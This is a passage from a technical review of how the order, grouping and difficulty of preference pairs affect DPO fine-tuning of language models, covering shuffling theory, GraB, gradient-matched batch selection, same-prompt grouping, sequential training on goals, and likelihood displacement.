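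The learning-rate schedule can reverse this. If the rate falls linearly from 0.02 to zero, which leaves the total about the same, the sorted run ends at about +0.19, on the side of the cluster it saw first. The learning rate in DPO usually decays this way, so the last pairs in a sorted dataset may not have the most influence.

Smith and colleagues derive the general rule behind these numbers. To first order in the learning rate, one epoch of SGD is equivalent to a single large step on the full dataset, whatever the order of the batches. Batch order matters only through second-order terms, which have the same form as the correction derived earlier for two successive pairs. If the gradients stay constant as the parameters move, these terms vanish, and noise that cancels over the epoch has no effect on the final parameters.

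### Random reshuffling compared with independent draws

How fast training approaches the optimum depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. A high κ means a long narrow valley, in which plain gradient descent makes slow progress. Cha, Lee and Yun (2023), in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, compare worst-case rates for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. With n updates per epoch and K epochs, the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum is as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

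| Order of examples | Remaining gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | κ/(nK) | none on K |
| Random reshuffling | κ²/(nK²) | K at least about κ |
| GraB, a planned order | κ³/(n²K²) | K at least about κ |

The ratios between rows show that reshuffling improves on independent draws by a factor of K/κ, so it is better only when the number of epochs, K, exceeds the condition number, κ. GraB improves on reshuffling by a factor of n/κ.

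Cha and colleagues also prove that if every individual loss is convex, no choice of permutations can guarantee a gap smaller than about κ²/(n²K²). If some individual losses may be nonconvex, this lower bound rises to κ³/(n²K²), which GraB attains. A better ordering method could therefore improve on GraB's worst-case rate by at most a factor of κ.

Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, argue that training for fewer epochs than κ is the realistic case for large language models, because their losses have very uneven curvature and their training runs are short. Earlier work that they cite proved that reshuffling cannot beat independent draws in this case, but a bad order can still do much worse. Kim and colleagues construct problems on which repeating one fixed order leaves a gap about n times as large as independent draws would,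 and the gap can be much larger still if some individual losses are nonconvex.

A good order also provably exists in this regime, but the proof gives no practical way to find it. Its guarantee beats independent draws only when the total number of updates exceeds roughly H²κ², where H can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters and a run of 469 updates, the theorem guarantees no gain.

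### How GraB chooses an order

*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) notes that, within an epoch, the model drifts from the path of full-dataset training when the gradients seen so far are unrepresentative. A good order therefore keeps the running total of deviations from the mean gradient small at every point. Finding such an order is known as the herding problem.

The obvious method is greedy and picks, at each step, the example whose gradient brings the running total closest to zero. Lu and colleagues show that for some sets of two-dimensional vectors, the greedy total grows in proportion to n, while the total in a random order grows only with √n. The greedy method also has to store every gradient.

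GraB avoids this storage by improving the order a little in each epoch:

1. As training computes each example's gradient, subtract the average gradient from the previous epoch.
2. Keep a running sum of these deviations, giving each one a plus or minus sign, whichever makes the sum smaller.
3. Place examples with a plus sign at the front of the next epoch's order and those with a minus sign at the back, filling inwards from the end.
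4. Update the model as usual, and use the new order in the next epoch.

Two successive examples with the same deviation get opposite signs, so one moves to the front and the other to the back. Eight examples with constant deviations of +1 or −1 show the effect:

| Epoch | Order of deviations | Largest running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + − − − − | 4 |
| 2 | + + − − − − + + | 2 |
| 3 | + − − + + − − + | 1 |

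In this example, each pass halves the largest total. In general, each pass brings the largest total halfway to the level that the sign-choosing step can maintain.

A herded order also produces diverse batches. The sum of B consecutive examples' deviations from the mean gradient is the difference between two running totals. If no running total exceeds H in size, a batch's average gradient differs from the mean by at most 2H/B, whereas the error of a random batch typically shrinks only as 1/√B. Cutting the table's third-epoch order into batches of two puts one plus and one minus in every batch. GraB therefore changes grouping as well as order, and we cannot tell from its results which of the two helps.

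Lu and colleagues tested GraB on four small models: a linear classifier, an image network, a recurrent language model, and a tiny version of the language model BERT. GraB generally reached lower training and validation loss than reshuffling in the same number of epochs, without being tuned separately. Computing an order in the first epoch and then keeping it fixed did not work well. Reusing the order from the end of a full run worked as well as GraB itself for the linear classifier, but not for the image network, where a good order depends on which minimum training is approaching.

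### Do these results apply to one epoch of DPO?

For nonconvex losses such as those of neural networks, Lu and colleagues bound the average squared length of the gradient over T updates. The main term is T^(−2/3) for GraB and n^(1/3) · T^(−2/3) for reshuffling. Both bounds also contain a term proportional to n/T. After one epoch T equals n, so this term is the same size however large n is, and neither bound guarantees progress.

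GraB also needs gradients from earlier epochs, so in a one-epoch run it would use its starting order throughout. An engineer could compute all the gradients in an extra pass before training, which would roughly double the compute. But those gradients would soon be out of date, because gradients can change considerably within an epoch, as they did in the HelpSteer3 runs.

The theorems also assume smoothness (gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters move) and a limit on how far any one example's gradient can lie from the mean. Both assumptions seem reasonable for DPO, though the second may hold less well for very long responses. The theorems describe plain SGD with a constant learning rate, whereas DPO typically uses Adam with learning-rate warm-up and decay. For a single epoch, the variance calculation and the damage from bad orders are more relevant than the fast convergence rates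 for good orders. Both suggest avoiding long stretches of similar batches, which shuffling already does.

### Choosing a batch to match a gradient

Another way to reduce variance is to draw a large random batch and train only on a small subset whose gradient resembles that of the whole batch. *Towards Sustainable Learning* (Yang and colleagues) used this approach for image and text classifiers. *Mini-batch Coresets for Memory-efficient Language Model Training on Data Mixtures* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to fine-tuning language models and called the method CoLM.

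CoLM selects 64 examples from a random 128. It scales the gradients as Adam would, then groups the examples of each large data source by their gradients and picks the most central ones. It keeps every example from small sources, since a batch contains too few of them to identify a typical one. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, for 1,000 updates on mathematics problems from 14 sources of very unequal size.

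| Batches | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, 64 | 50.1 |
| Random, 128 | 52.6 |
| Random, 256 | 55.3 |
| CoLM, 64 chosen from 128 | 56.6 |

Lower variance cannot explain the whole gain, because random batches of 128 had lower gradient variance than CoLM's batches but scored four points lower. In an ablation, picking central examples without regard to source scored 51.5, and keeping all the examples from small sources raised the score to 54.6. Keeping them all changes the data mixture. If small sources supply 13 of the 128 candidates, their share rises from 10% of the candidates to 20% of the examples used. Much of CoLM's benefit may therefore come from selection that gives small sources more weight.

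Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching*, keep the mixture roughly fixed. Their method, PartitionSel, gives each domain a quota in proportion to its share of the candidate batch. (A partition matroid is the mathematical name for a set of such quotas.) It then looks for non-negative weights w that maximize

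Σᵢ wᵢ·μᵢ − (η/2) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ·(gᵢ·gⱼ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and η is the learning rate. The score μᵢ mainly measures how well gᵢ agrees with the gradient on a small validation batch. The second sum penalizes similar gradients. The algorithm adds one example at a time, recomputes the weights, and stops when the quotas are full.

Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems, choosing 64 of every 128 examples. GREATS, an earlier method, uses a similar score without quotas. The per-domain variant applies GREATS to each domain separately.

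| Selection | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 60.1 |
| CoLM | 61.2 |
| GREATS | 62.4 |
| GREATS, per domain | 62.6 |
| PartitionSel | 63.6 |

PartitionSel's advantage over GREATS depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of SAT questions. Without it, the advantage shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.2, although PartitionSel still beats random selection by 2.6. It also beats DoReMi, which uses a small proxy model to learn a fixed weight for each domain, averaging 66.0 against 61.3 on three benchmarks. On a chemistry dataset, with a quarter of the examples selected, its average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for random selection.

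PartitionSel's batches contained fewer pairs of conflicting gradients (those with a negative inner product) than the per-domain method's batches. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the way PartitionSel coordinates choices across domains. But the second sum in the formula rewards opposed gradients, so the reduction more likely comes from μᵢ, which favours examples whose gradients all agree with the validation gradient.

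Avoiding conflict is also a different goal from reducing variance. In the two-cluster example, ignoring variation within clusters, just over half of the pairs of examples in a balanced batch conflict with each other. A single-cluster batch has no conflicts but over 30 times the variance. The success of PartitionSel is therefore evidence for steering training towards a validation set, but only weak evidence for diverse batches. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

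### Reaching a different solution

The convergence rates above describe how quickly a model approaches a fixed optimum, so a better order gets it there sooner. Grouping could also change where training ends up. These effects are hard to tell apart after a single epoch, because a model that has made more progress toward the same optimum also gives different answers. Training the slower run for longer would help to distinguish them.

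Smith and colleagues show how batches can change the destination. They hold the makeup of the batches fixed and average over all possible orders. With a small but finite learning rate η, the average run then follows the path of ideal, infinitely gradual training on a modified loss:

L + (η/4) · ‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · V

V is the average squared distance between a batch gradient and the full gradient, which is the variance calculated earlier. The extra terms are an implicit regularizer, which means they favour some solutions over others without being written into the loss. The V term favours parameters at which the batches have similar gradients. In the two-cluster example, this term is more than 16 times as large with single-cluster batches as with random batches.

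V moves the parameters only through its slope, so a large V has no effect if it is the same everywhere. Suppose one cluster has the loss 3(θ − 1)²/2 and the other has (θ + 1)²/2. Their average is lowest at θ = 0.5, and training on balanced batches settles there. If each epoch instead consists of two single-cluster batches in random order, the average end point at a learning rate of 0.1 is 0.54, close to the 0.53 that the modified loss predicts. The shift is towards the cluster with the steeper loss, where the two gradients differ less. At a learning rate of 0.01, the shift falls to 0.004.

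The order of batches has an effect when it is not averaged out. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a modified loss for a particular sequence of batches. This loss adds a pressure towards parameters where gradients late in the epoch point in the same direction as early ones. In a dataset sorted by difficulty, that would mean aligning the gradients of the hard pairs with those of the easy ones, though the derivation does not show whether this improves the model.

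Experiments suggest that implicit regularization can matter in practice. Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with a small learning rate, adding the regularizer to the loss explicitly. Test accuracy rose, and the regularizer's best coefficient equalled the best learning rate for ordinary training. These results support the formula, but the runs used random batches, so they do not test it on clustered ones. Smith and colleagues also caution that the regularizer may not help every model.

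For DPO the effect is probably small. In the HelpSteer3 runs, which used plain SGD, one update at the peak learning rate should have lowered the loss on its own batch by about 0.015. The two extra terms together come to a quarter of that, or about 0.004, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. Clustered batches could make these terms larger. The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of updates per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

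The regularizer does not change the best solutions if a model can fit every training example perfectly, because all the individual gradients, and therefore V, are zero at the optimum. One epoch of DPO usually stops well before that point, while many pairs still have substantial weight in the gradient.

With Adam, as explained earlier, the destination can depend on the batches more directly. For one example per update and a long average of squared gradients, Baek and colleagues show that each parameter moves over an epoch approximately in proportion to

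(full gradient) / √(sum of the squared gradients from each update)

If the formula extends to larger batches, only its denominator depends on the grouping. In an experiment, batch size also changed the final classifier on random data, so the effect is not limited to the datasets constructed for the proof.

Their analysis leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator in practice. Earlier work they cite found that Adam with this constant eventually approaches the same solution as plain gradient descent, because the gradients become so small that the constant dominates the denominator. One epoch of DPO ends long before that stage, so grouping would matter mainly by changing how quickly each parameter moves.

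## Should a batch hold similar prompts or varied ones?

Comparisons that share a prompt and its responses probably belong in the same batch, at least when training a reward model. The evidence is indirect for prompts that are only similar, such as two algebra problems. Researchers have measured whether the gradients for different goals conflict and have trained models on one goal after another, but these experiments do not compare batches of similar prompts with batches of varied ones.

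### Several comparisons from one prompt

The best-known case for same-prompt batches comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained with human feedback before DPO existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. When the researchers shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

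They then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. The reward model stopped overfitting, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. Each batch held 64 prompts, and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to repetition. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight comparisons, so if the comparisons are shuffled, the model can train on the same text in eight separate updates during one epoch. Their reward model overfitted quickly when trained for several epochs, and repeating responses within an epoch has a similar effect. Suppose the annotator ranked response A above B, C and D. Before the model compares A with D, earlier updates may already have given A's text a high score and D's a low one. The model can then get the comparison right without learning anything that applies to new responses.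 With grouping, each response contributes to only one update per epoch.

Grouping also saves computation. The reward model processes each of the nine responses once, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72 passes.

This result does not isolate the effect of grouping, because other things may have changed with it. If each shuffled batch held 64 comparisons, one epoch over the 33,000 prompts would have taken 3,100 to 18,600 updates, depending on the number of responses per prompt. The grouped version, with 64 prompts per batch, needed about 516. InstructGPT's training used Adam, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so the extra updates would have moved the model much further. Grouping also changed how much each prompt counts. In a shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as one with four, but the grouped loss divides by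 the number of comparisons, so every prompt counts equally.

Spreading comparisons over several updates does not by itself make a model fit them more closely. In the earlier one-parameter example, two identical pairs moved the parameter less when they were applied one after the other than when they shared an update. The overfitting therefore more likely came from the number of updates than from separating the comparisons. Shuffled batches of 2,304 comparisons would have been a good control, because they would have spread each prompt's comparisons across batches without adding updates.

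### Does this carry over to DPO?

DPO applies the same logistic loss to implicit rewards, so a response that appears in several pairs also gets repeated updates. Four responses ranked from best to worst give six pairs. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so if all six are in one update, the net pushes on the four responses are in the proportions +3, +1, −1 and −3. If the pairs are spread across separate updates, the second-best response goes up in two updates and down in a third, and the worst goes down in three. Repetition could plausibly cause overfitting in DPO too, but the InstructGPT experiment involved a reward model, and a language model that learns token probabilities may respond differently.

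Disagreement among annotators is another reason to keep such pairs together. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes more than 2,582 sets of responses, each judged by at least ten people. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer response A to response B and four prefer B. If all ten labels are in the same update, their gradients cancel when the margin in favour of A reaches log(6/4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. If the labels were in separate updates, the margin would move back and forth around that value, as with the opposed pairs earlier, but only slightly at the usual DPO learning rates.

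Some recent reward-model training still follows InstructGPT. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, built a Chinese preference dataset with about five responses and twelve comparisons per prompt. Their software puts all of a prompt's responses in one batch if they fit and moves any excess to the next batch. It skips comparisons between responses in different batches, so if five responses split into three and two, only four of the ten possible comparisons remain. Wen and colleagues justify the scheme by its efficiency and by the risk of overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues described. Their ablations vary how they built the dataset but not how they batched it, so their reward model's good scores are little evidence of whether the scheme helps.

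The practice of keeping a prompt's responses together may spread more because it saves training time than because it reduces overfitting. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts a prompt and all its responses into one sequence, so the model processes the prompt only once. A mask stops each response from attending to the others, and the position numbers restart with each response, so the results are the same as if each response were processed separately. The method works for both reward models and DPO. On three datasets, it cut training time by about 20% at the same batch size, and by 37% to 49% when larger batches filled the memory it freed. The benefit shrinks or disappears when responses are much longer than prompts, as with reasoning models.

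Packing three or more responses to a prompt also puts all their comparisons into the same update. Cho measures speed and memory, not the quality of the trained model. The datasets in those experiments have only two responses per prompt, which Cho notes is true of almost all public preference data. Those two responses already share an update because the DPO loss needs both, and the prompt has no other comparisons to group with theirs.

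### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

An engineer who can generate new responses has to decide how to divide a batch. A batch of 64 responses could cover 64 prompts once or four prompts 16 times. If responses to the same prompt have similar gradients, each extra one adds less information than a response to a new prompt. With P prompts and G items per prompt, the gradient has the same variance as one from a batch of

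P·G / ( 1 + (G − 1)·ρ )

independent items, where ρ is the correlation between the gradients of two items from the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues describe comparisons from one prompt as very correlated but do not give a figure. For their largest batches, with 64 prompts and 36 comparisons each, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,304 |
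| 0.05 | 838 |
| 0.2 | 288 |
| 1 | 64 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of the extra comparisons, so they are a poor substitute for more prompts. They are still worth having if the annotators' rankings already provide them and the model needs only nine passes to process 36 of them.

The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compares GRPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method InstructGPT used after training its reward model. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response is, so it can work with one response per prompt. GRPO has no critic and needs at least two.

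In one check, Wei and colleagues froze a model partway through training and varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the batch size fixed. For each setting, they measured the cosine between the batch gradient and a much more precise estimate of the true gradient. They did this for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and for small networks controlling a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah.

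How the batch was divided between prompts and responses per prompt made little difference. For PPO, the cosine either barely changed or was highest with few responses per prompt. For GRPO with batches of 4,096, using 16 responses per prompt came within 0.015 of the best division in every setting. According to the paper's formula for the effect of batch size, doubling the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 in HalfCheetah with 25-step episodes should raise GRPO's cosine by about 0.08, several times the gain from choosing the best group size.

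These results suggest that responses to the same prompt are only weakly correlated in reinforcement learning, where the model writes each response separately and each has its own reward. Wei and colleagues did not study preference pairs. Two pairs that share a chosen response should be more strongly correlated, because they share part of their gradients. The check also measured the accuracy of single gradients, not the quality of models trained with different divisions.

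### Do different goals have conflicting gradients?

Prompts can also be similar in a looser sense if they come from the same task or serve the same goal. If making a model more helpful tends to make it less safe, a batch that mixes the two goals will contain gradients that partly cancel. If the goals' gradients are perpendicular, they don't cancel, and the correction derived earlier for pairs used in succession is also zero, so under plain gradient descent it should hardly matter whether the goals share batches.

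Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, compared gradients from two very different tasks. They applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that can answer questions about images and generate images. Before training, they computed the gradients of 200 preference pairs for question answering and 200 for image generation, and took the cosine between one gradient from each task.

| Pairs compared | Mean cosine |
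|---|---|
| Answering and generation, 7 billion parameters | −0.0001 |
| Answering and generation, 1 billion parameters | −0.003 |
| Two answering pairs, 7 billion parameters | +0.040 |
| Two generation pairs, 7 billion parameters | +0.006 |

The last two rows show that even pairs from the same task have nearly perpendicular gradients, because most of each pair's gradient is specific to that pair. The near-zero cosines between tasks in the first two rows could therefore hide a conflict between the tasks' average gradients. A rough correction divides the cosine between tasks by the geometric mean of the cosines within them. For the larger model this gives −0.0001/√(0.040 × 0.006), or about −0.006, still practically zero. If the smaller model had the same cosines within tasks, its −0.003 would become about −0.19, a mild conflict.

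Treating these tasks as two compatible goals has another problem. When Rao and Rachuri trained on generation alone, the loss stayed at about 0.69, the value at which the model has no preference between the two images. The generation gradients may have been mostly noise, and noisy gradients tend to be nearly perpendicular to any other gradient. The lack of conflict between a learnable task and an apparently unlearnable one is therefore weak evidence about whether helpfulness and safety conflict.

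The gradients showed little conflict in direction but differed greatly in size. Image-generation gradients were 11 to 14 times as large as question-answering gradients, mainly because an image consists of 576 tokens and a text answer of about 30 to 100. Rao and Rachuri blame this imbalance for the poor results of joint training. DPO on question answering alone raised the answer score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, whereas joint training with equal weights lowered it by 0.01. But when they reweighted the losses to balance the gradients, the score rose by only 0.01 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Because reweighting did not recover most of the lost gain, the imbalance is at best part of the explanation.

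An imbalance like this gives one reason to keep tasks in separate batches. Suppose an answering gradient has length 1, a perpendicular generation gradient has length 14, and the software clips gradients to a maximum length of 1. In a mixed batch, the average gradient has length 7.02, and clipping reduces its answering part from 0.5 to 0.07, so two mixed updates give answering a total of 0.14. With separate batches, clipping shortens only the generation gradient, and answering gets its full length of 1, about seven times as much. Adam without clipping would not have this effect, because its running averages cover both kinds of batch. Reweighting the losses is a more direct remedy, since it does not require uniform batches.

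### Training on one goal after another

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* tests complete separation by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one goal and then on another. It does this in both orders for each of four datasets. Training changes only LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that make up about 1% of the model. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs for which training has increased the model's preference for the chosen response. An untrained model scores 50%.

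| Dataset and order | First goal, after its own stage | First goal, at the end | Second goal, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
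| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

The second stage lowered accuracy on the first goal in five of the eight runs, by between 5.6 and 10.7 points. Accuracy on harmlessness did not fall in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with very clear labels. On UltraFeedback, accuracy on both goals kept improving whichever came first. The clearest conflict was in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where training on harmlessness alone reduced accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, well below the untrained model's score.

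The averages hide changes in opposite directions. When training on HH-RLHF moved from helpfulness to harmlessness, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average fell. The pairs that the model had ranked most confidently after the first stage lost the most on HH-RLHF but gained the most on UltraFeedback.

Gradient cosines did not predict any of this. The cosines between the current goal and the previous one ranged only from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs. In the UltraFeedback run that ended with honesty, the cosine was +0.004, yet the average margin on instruction-following rose from 8.2 to 15.1 during the honesty stage. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* concludes that direct opposition between gradients was probably not the main cause of forgetting. Noise could also have hidden a real relationship, because the measurements cover only five to eight points per run and don't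 include the within-goal comparison that Rao and Rachuri made.

The order in which the two goals were trained affected the final models less than the forgetting might suggest. No goal's final accuracy differed by more than 3.8 points between the two orders. If the second goal simply overwrote the first, each goal should score much higher when trained last. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness ended slightly higher when trained first. These are single runs, with evaluation sets of roughly 400 to 1,000 pairs, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

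Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found something similar with more sources. They divided UltraFeedback into nine datasets by the origin of the prompts and trained four kinds of small model on three, six or nine of them, one after another. Most of their experiments used IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, so that training moves each pair's margin toward a target instead of pushing it up without limit. For each set of sources, they tried three orders and compared the models' relative log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Changing the order never altered these by more than twice as much as retraining with a different random seed.

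Their theory explains why order might matter so little. In both studies, each stage uses the model from the end of the previous stage as its reference, and the loss depends only on how far the model moves from that reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source therefore adds a fixed change to the relative log-probabilities, and the total change is the same in any order. Real training stops before the optimum, so this result holds only approximately.

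### Why sequential training differs from pooled training

The same theory shows that sequential training can produce a different result from pooled training on the same data. Suppose two sources contain the same pair with the same label, and training uses IPO with β = 0.1. The optimum increases the gap between the two log-probabilities by 1/(2β) = 5. Pooled training on both sources therefore increases the gap by 5. Sequential training increases it by 5 in the first stage, resets the reference model, and adds another 5 in the second, for a total of 10. If the sources have opposite labels, the total is zero either way.

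Resetting the reference model between stages may account for part of the apparent transfer between compatible goals in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. The reset returns every training margin to zero, so pairs that had saturated regain their full weight. The margins on UltraFeedback, measured against the original model throughout, roughly doubled in the second stage, but a second stage on more of the same data might have raised them similarly. The learning rate also restarts at each stage, which gives the later data larger updates than they would get at the end of one long run.

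A pooled run on the shuffled mixture, with one fixed reference model and the same total number of updates, would show how much of the forgetting comes from separating the goals. That share might be smaller than the table suggests, because a model trained on two conflicting goals may well score below a specialist on both. Part of the fall from 67.0% to 61.4% could therefore occur even if the goals were mixed throughout training. The main experiments in the two studies compare different orders but don't include a pooled run like this.

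Even with that control, these studies would provide little evidence about ordinary batches of similar prompts. Each HH-RLHF stage lasted about 281 updates, and the model never trained on the first goal again after the first stage. Shuffling the 562 batches, while keeping each batch to one goal, would typically cut the longest run on either goal to about nine updates. The model would have little time to forget the other goal, and the next batch on that goal would soon correct any drift. In the toy example in the section on stochastic gradient descent, shuffled single-cluster batches likewise gave a much smaller error than sorted ones.

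None of the studies above directly compares batches of similar prompts with batches of varied ones, using the same preference pairs and shuffling the batches in both cases. For the standard DPO loss, theory modestly favors varied batches because batches of similar prompts have noisier gradients. Large differences in gradient length between tasks could reverse that preference when clipping is active. RPO may be another exception because it relies on comparisons between similar prompts.

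## Should easy and hard pairs be mixed, or should training go from easy to hard?

Leaving out the hardest pairs often improves a model's scores on chat benchmarks. The evidence for keeping them and sorting the data from easy to hard is weaker. Several studies report gains of a few points from sorting, but in at least two of them the hard pairs probably also received smaller updates in the sorted runs, which is close to leaving some of them out. The most direct test of mixing easy and hard pairs within a batch found no benefit, though it used one model and one small dataset.

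### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

A pair is often hard because its two responses are nearly alike. DPO can then lower the probability of both, the likelihood displacement that an earlier section traced to the squeezing effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) showed that this can happen even with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The paper calls such displacement catastrophic because the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning. Displacement is benign when the probability goes to equally good answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but lowercase "yes" was among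 the tokens that gained.

The explanation lies in the last layer of the network. To predict the next token, a language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, then takes its inner product with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. These inner products are the logits. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between their output vectors. In this made-up example with two dimensions, that difference is (0.5, −0.5):

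| Token | Output vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but both logits fall. "Never" is the more strongly negative word, so moving away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a general condition. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small DPO step on the pair,

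change in log π(y_c | x) ≈ C · ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r )

change in log π(y_r | x) ≈ C · ( g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

where C is the step size times the pair's weight, β·σ(−m). Because the inner product g_c·g_r appears in both lines, neither probability can change independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2, and C is 1:

| Cosine between the gradients | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
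|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +5.0 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |

The gap grows in every row, but the chosen response loses probability too once the cosine exceeds 0.5, which is the length of the chosen gradient divided by that of the rejected gradient. If the chosen gradient were longer, a high cosine would instead raise the rejected response's probability. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often longer, which would explain why both probabilities usually fall. They also show, in a simplified model, that the inner product of the two gradients grows as the responses share more tokens.

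Razin and colleagues turn a similar idea into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of each response. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues picked groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five percentiles of the score and trained on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, a count of textual differences, did not predict displacement.

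Displacement made two chat models less safe in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They trained the models to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of responses the models had written themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop, as did keeping up to 15%.

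Displacement is probably less harmful in ordinary instruction following, where DPO usually works well, as Razin and colleagues point out. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used CHES scores to remove the pairs most prone to displacement from UltraFeedback, and this did not help. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 9.37% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The win rate was 8.13% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.16% when they kept 50%.

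As with squeezing in general, the grouping of pairs into batches should matter little here, because easy pairs in the same batch would offset the harm about as much as easy pairs in the next one.

### Wrong labels and limited capacity

Hard pairs are also more likely to have the wrong label. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label pairs of summaries for which human annotators had recorded their confidence. The less confident the annotators were, the less often the model agreed with them.

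DPO gives such errors more weight as training proceeds. If the model has learned a preference well enough to give correctly labelled pairs a margin of 2, a similar pair with its label reversed has a margin of −2 and gets 7.4 times their weight. In a shuffled run, some mislabelled pairs come early, when all pairs have about the same weight, whereas a sorted run that puts them last shows them all to the model after it has learned the opposite preference. The effect is smaller at low values of β, which keep the margins closer to zero.

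Third, a pair may be correctly labelled but beyond the model's ability, such as a choice between two translations in a language it handles poorly. Gao and colleagues argue that this is the main problem.

### Training on the easiest pairs only

Difficulty is a good basis for arranging data only if it is consistent from run to run. To test this, Gao and colleagues tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 DPO runs, ten for each of four models, with different subsets of the training data. For each pair, they recorded the step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time. This measure takes a lot of compute because it requires testing the model after every update, but held-out DPO loss gives nearly the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.93.

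To rank a whole dataset, they averaged each pair's held-out loss over three random splits of the data into halves.

The main experiment used supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The datasets were UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, a smaller set of about 7,000 pairs with better labels. Each run lasted one epoch with β = 0.01 and batches of 64. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for randomly ordered data and reused it for the other runs, which if anything favours the random runs.

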